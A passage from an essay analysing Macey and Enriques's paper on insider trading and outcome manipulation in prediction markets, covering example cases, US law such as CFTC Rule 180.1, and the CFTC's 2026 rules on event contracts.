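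On this view, a price that jumps before an announcement shows that the market is working. The contract on the winner of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize rose from about 2 percent to more than 70 percent in the hours before the announcement. Macey and Enriques see that as a problem with the Nobel Institute's security, not with the market. But Hanson's test is whether information improves decisions, and by that test a few hours' notice of a prize has almost no value.

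The argument also relies on forecasts being valuable enough to protect but not valuable enough to justify much policing. If forecasts are the "modest public good" described in the paper, losing a little accuracy to an insider-trading ban would be a modest loss.

The evidence on how common insiders are can also be read in two ways. According to Macey and Enriques, Gomez-Cram and colleagues identified 967 likely insider accounts on Polymarket, with 0.2 percent of volume and 1.3 percent of profits. If insiders are that rare, they can't be the main reason prices are accurate, and removing them would do little harm to accuracy. The same accounts appeared in 6 percent of markets, which Macey and Enriques call sporadic. Yet they call insider trading in shares commonplace, based on estimates that it precedes one in five mergers and one in twenty earnings announcements. The methods differ, but 6 percent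 of markets isn't obviously rarer than one in twenty earnings announcements.

But most unusual-looking trades probably don't come from insiders. The bets that Mitts and Ofir's screen flagged won 75.0 percent of the time, close to the 74.4 percent their prices implied. Only the bets with the highest scores won much more often than their prices implied, and winning bets tend to score higher because the score includes profit.

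Macey and Enriques are most persuasive when they argue against banning all trading on non-public information. The French trader who commissioned a private poll before the 2024 election had non-public information, but he had paid for it and betrayed nobody's trust to get it. A ban on trades like his would remove the research that other bettors' losses pay for.

### Contracts that tempt people to change the result

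Macey and Enriques are mainly concerned with outcome manipulation. They call a contract "corruption-prone" if people in the market can materially influence the event it pays on, either themselves or through others, even if nobody shows that a particular trader meant to cheat. They worry less about price manipulation, which they think usually costs the manipulator money and soon corrects itself. That is reasonable for busy markets but less so for small ones like Manifold's, where more than half of a false price move remained after two months.

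Narrow questions are the easiest to rig. One player has little influence over a baseball team's season record, but a pitcher controls whether the next pitch is a strike. In November 2025 federal prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches for gamblers. Pitchers often miss the strike zone, so one deliberate miss looks normal, and punishing cheats afterwards works badly. Macey and Enriques would therefore not list contracts on individual pitches. Matthew Turk, John Holden and Todd Haugh, whose paper they cite, would instead treat any manipulation of the outcome as automatically illegal and pursue it aggressively. That would preserve more forecasts but depends on catching the manipulators.

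The legal precedent is life insurance. Britain's Life Assurance Act of 1774 voided any policy whose buyer had no interest in the insured person's life, even if nobody had tried to kill that person. A wife could insure her husband, but a stranger who would only gain from his death could not.

The idea of refusing a dangerous contract in advance carries over from insurance to prediction markets, but the insurance rule itself fits them poorly. Taken literally, it would void most election bets, because few bettors would suffer a matching loss if their side of the bet came true. A personal stake doesn't make a bet safe either. A candidate who bets on their own withdrawal has a bigger stake in the event than anyone, but also decides whether it happens.

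Macey and Enriques propose a presumption against listing, which an exchange could overcome with safeguards such as position limits, independent verification or a ban on trading by the people who control the result. Averaging Bitcoin's price, as Polymarket now does, is one such safeguard. They would also make exceptions where the stakes are very low or the contract is useful for hedging. They use the hedging exception to allow contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, which twelve people make. But they also say that businesses hardly use prediction markets for hedging, so the usefulness of the forecast would be a better reason to allow these contracts.

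### Four contracts under the test

The paper doesn't discuss all of the following contracts, but its test implies roughly these answers:

| Contract | Who may know early | Who can change the result | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next month's inflation figure | Government statisticians | Almost nobody | List |
| A merger by a certain date | Executives and advisers | Executives and boards | List, but bar insiders |
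| A military strike by a certain date | Officials and soldiers | A few leaders | Presume against listing |
| A word spoken in a speech | The speaker and staff | The speaker | Presume against listing |

The inflation figure resembles the unemployment rate, which Macey and Enriques give as an example of something no single person controls. An economist with better data on rents could trade freely, but a statistician who had seen the official number could not, because of a duty to the agency. Banning the statistician's trade would make the price only slightly less accurate, and only briefly, since everyone else learns the number soon afterwards.

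The reasons behind the stock-market rules apply almost fully to prediction markets on company news. A trade on a secret plan for SpaceX and Tesla to merge, the paper's example, can reveal the plan and raise the cost of the deal. The executives could also delay signing until after the contract's deadline to win a bet, but they have far more at stake in the merger, at least while these markets stay small.

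Other company contracts are about results already settled inside the company. In May 2026 prosecutors and the CFTC accused a Google engineer of looking up the company's unreleased list of top searches and making about $1.2 million on 23 contracts. The case was about secrecy, because knowing the list didn't let the engineer change it. Employers can protect such secrets by enforcing confidentiality, while other people keep forecasting.

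The military strike is the hardest of the four cases. The presumption covers events that do grave harm and are of little use to forecast, but advance notice of a strike could save lives. Macey and Enriques would ban a contract on a biological attack on Israel but see no problem with one on regime change in Iran, even though killing the leader could be one way to win it. The seriousness of the event can't explain why they treat the two contracts differently.

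A better reason to exclude a contract on whether a strike will happen this week is that insiders' bets before the Maduro and Iran operations put secrets at risk and gave the public very little usable warning. A contract on whether two countries will be at war within a year could be worth keeping, because analysts can usefully research that question months ahead and a single soldier is less likely to know the answer.

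People's control over an outcome is most obvious when the bet is on which words they will say. During an earnings call, the chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange read out the whole list of words that people had bet on. Hardly anybody needs forecasts of this kind, but manipulating these bets also does little harm, and mostly to people betting for fun. Macey and Enriques don't insist on banning even these contracts, because they suggest that exchanges might decide for themselves about contracts whose manipulation does no public harm.

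### Officials, traders and reporters

Hanson thinks officials should face the same rules for trading as for talking to reporters, which would mean that betting on a secret is not a special offence. Both activities can spread information that an employer or government wanted to keep private, and both offer a reward. The trader gets money, while a reporter's source may get favourable coverage, revenge on a rival or a policy change.

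Macey and Enriques accept part of this. They think a soldier commits the same underlying wrong by selling operational plans to a foreign intelligence service, publishing them online, telling a relative or betting on them. They would punish the soldier in each case and let other people keep trading. So the disagreement is mostly about whether betting makes the breach worse or easier to commit.

One reply is that the information may be stolen. A company that pays to produce a secret has a claim to the profits from it, and an employee who bets on the secret takes some of those profits. Reporters' sources can also take information that belongs to an employer, but some of them expose fraud or danger that the public needs to know about. Traders can profit from any secret on which somebody has listed a contract, whether or not its release benefits the public.

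Another reply is that officials receive information in order to do their jobs, and an official who can bet on it may delay an announcement until the bets are in place. People who leak to reporters can also have selfish motives, but a reporter can ask about those motives, check the facts and leave out details that would endanger troops, while market prices appear without any such review.

People also share less with colleagues who might bet on what they hear, just as they do with colleagues who leak to newspapers. Exchanges may make this worse because they let people profit from many small secrets that no newspaper would print. Bettors can lose confidence in the market too if they expect to face officials who already know the answer, although Macey and Enriques see no need for the law to protect bettors from better-informed opponents.

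The two kinds of leak also differ in how well they inform the public. A source usually wants the information published, while a trader profits only as long as others don't have it. Van Dyke's alleged bets before the Maduro raid gave the public far less warning than a newspaper report would have. Hanson's comparison therefore supports treating the two equally more than it supports expecting equal benefits from them.

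The argument is most persuasive for official information that is private but not classified. An official who discusses such information with a reporter may risk only their job, but trading on it for personal gain can be illegal under the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on futures.

### What US law forbids

The CFTC's main rule against insider trading is Rule 180.1, adopted in 2011 and modelled on the rule for shares. It forbids fraud in futures, swaps and event contracts. Trading on non-public information breaks the rule if the trader got the information by deception or used it in breach of a duty to its source. When it adopted the rule, the CFTC said traders didn't need to have equal information.

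Supreme Court cases about share trading illustrate the distinction. In *Chiarella* (1980), a printer worked out the names of takeover targets from documents his employer was printing, and bought their shares. The court held that he owed no duty to the strangers who sold to him. In *O'Hagan* (1997), it held that a trader can still commit fraud by misusing information in breach of a duty to its source.

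Rule 180.1 therefore protects the owners of secrets, who are often outside the market, and gives casual traders no right to know what the other side knows. Under the rule, the forecast loses whatever information disloyal insiders would have added, but keeps what pollsters, weather modellers and people with permission to trade contribute.

Federal courts have limited how prosecutors can use broader fraud laws. In *Blaszczak* (2022), an appeals court held that confidential government information about an agency's decisions isn't "property" under those laws. In *Chastain* (2025), the same court held that business information counts only if it has commercial value to the company. Macey and Enriques think these limits are sensible and that existing law is nearly sufficient, but Haque (2026), in *Don't mention the rules*, argues that the CFTC must redefine insider trading before it can regulate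 these markets effectively. Lawmakers in Washington have put forward eight or more bills on the subject, and two of these would make it illegal for people who work for the federal government to trade on non-public information.

A rule against trading on stolen information is hard to apply to people who bet on their own plans, because they haven't stolen anything. In July 2026 the CFTC settled with George Santos over his bets on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. It found that he had tried to move the price by posting misleading statements about his plans. He had to give up $17,570, pay a $17,500 penalty and stop trading for three years. His posts gave the CFTC evidence of deception, so it might be harder to punish someone who bet on staying home and then did so without posting about it.

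The listing rules can deal with this earlier. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that event contracts on CFTC-regulated exchanges are subject to the Commodity Exchange Act and the agency's rules. The act requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Keeping other contracts off the exchange protects traders who forecast correctly from losing to someone who rigs the result. It also removes whatever honest traders could have contributed to the forecast, which matters less when the contract is about a word in a speech than when it is about a president's resignation. A contract that US exchanges refuse to list may also be listed abroad, on an exchange with looser rules.

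Exchanges' own bans go further than Rule 180.1. In early 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket barred candidates from betting on their own races, athletes on their own leagues and employees on contracts tied to their employers. These bans bring the market closer to equal access and keep out some people who could change the result. But they also exclude people whose employers wouldn't mind the trade, so the forecast loses information that nobody needed to protect.

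A trader who faces an insider-trading case from an exchange may also face one from the government. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the CFTC issued an advisory in February after an exchange closed two such cases against its own members, warning that the conduct had potentially violated Rule 180.1.

Macey and Enriques would leave most such bans to the exchanges, which lose fees if customers stop trusting them. But exchanges earn fees on trades whether or not prices are accurate, and heavy volume makes them look successful, so they have mixed reasons to police their customers. Allen Sirolly and colleagues, whom the paper cites, estimated that about a quarter of Polymarket's historical volume was wash trading, in which people in effect trade with themselves.

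### The CFTC's new rules

The CFTC began 2026 by withdrawing a 2024 proposal for broader bans on event contracts. In early December, its main new rules stood as follows:

| Date | What the rule does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October | Keeps licensed sportsbooks' bets out of the legal definition of a swap | Final |
| October | Writes event contracts into that definition | Proposed |
| November 23 | Sets permanent reporting rules and requires trader identification | Final, applies from January 29, 2027 |
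| December 3 | Restricts advertising, bonuses and credit-card deposits | Proposed |
| December 4 | Sets a public-interest test for sensitive contracts | Final, takes effect 60 days after publication |

Congress lets the CFTC block contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if they are against the public interest. The old regulation banned all five kinds whether or not they were against the public interest (Cahill, 2026). In June the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed deciding case by case. The agency approved the final version on December 4 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The rule can't take effect before February 2027.

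Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, reports that a contract now "involves" one of these activities only if an event in the activity determines the payout. A contract on whether the US will strike Iran would meet this test, but one on the price of oil after a strike probably wouldn't. Even for the first contract, the CFTC would have to consider the public interest.

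This test mainly protects people outside the market. It could allow more forecasts about wars than a flat ban would, but also more chances to profit from secrets. In July, the consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *CFTC comment on rulemaking* (2026) that officials with inside information could easily abuse contracts on war, and urged the agency to treat bets on elections and pending geopolitical events as contrary to the public interest.

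The June proposal also listed misuse of non-public information as a ground for blocking a contract. Macey and Enriques would consider such misuse only where a leak would do exceptional harm, or where the people who know the result can also influence it or how the contract settles. If the CFTC applied this ground broadly, it could block contracts on questions that only a few people can answer, where private information could improve the forecast most.

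Reviewing contracts one by one may also be too slow. The proposal allowed 90 days for each review, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Consults on Proposed Rules for Event Contracts*. By the CFTC's count, exchanges listed about 220 contracts in 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026. Many contracts would expire before a review ended, so the agency will have to rely on exchanges to screen most of them.

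The November rule, which replaces nine years of temporary staff letters, governs what exchanges report about event contracts that traders have fully paid for in advance. The CFTC's release, reproduced in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026), calls it an alternative reporting framework. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities. According to Breen's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*, the June proposal included traders' employers and occupations. An exchange with that information could easily notice a Google employee betting on Google's search rankings.

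Identification doesn't make any trade illegal, but it makes the other rules easier to enforce. It can help protect employers' secrets, keep athletes out of markets on their own leagues and stop one person from evading a position limit with several accounts. Insiders can still ask a friend to place the bet. Identification also reduces accuracy when lawful traders leave because they value their privacy or fear that a well-timed win will bring an investigation.

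The swap definition affects which cases the CFTC and prosecutors can bring. In Van Dyke's case, the judge left open whether the Maduro bets were swaps. The October proposal, described in Tupikova's *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (2026), would add event contracts to the definition. If the CFTC adopts it, insider-trading law would apply more clearly to future bets, which would mainly protect the owners of secrets. It would add no new ban on research, so any loss of accuracy should come from insiders who stop trading. It may not end the dispute over state gambling laws, on which courts have split (The Defiant, *US Event-Contract Rules*, 2026).

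Only the December 3 proposal deals directly with casual traders' losses. According to Gayed, it would restrict undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style odds displays and credit card deposits. These measures could save people money even when nobody has inside information. They could also make some forecasts worse if they kept away the heavy losers whose money pays for research.
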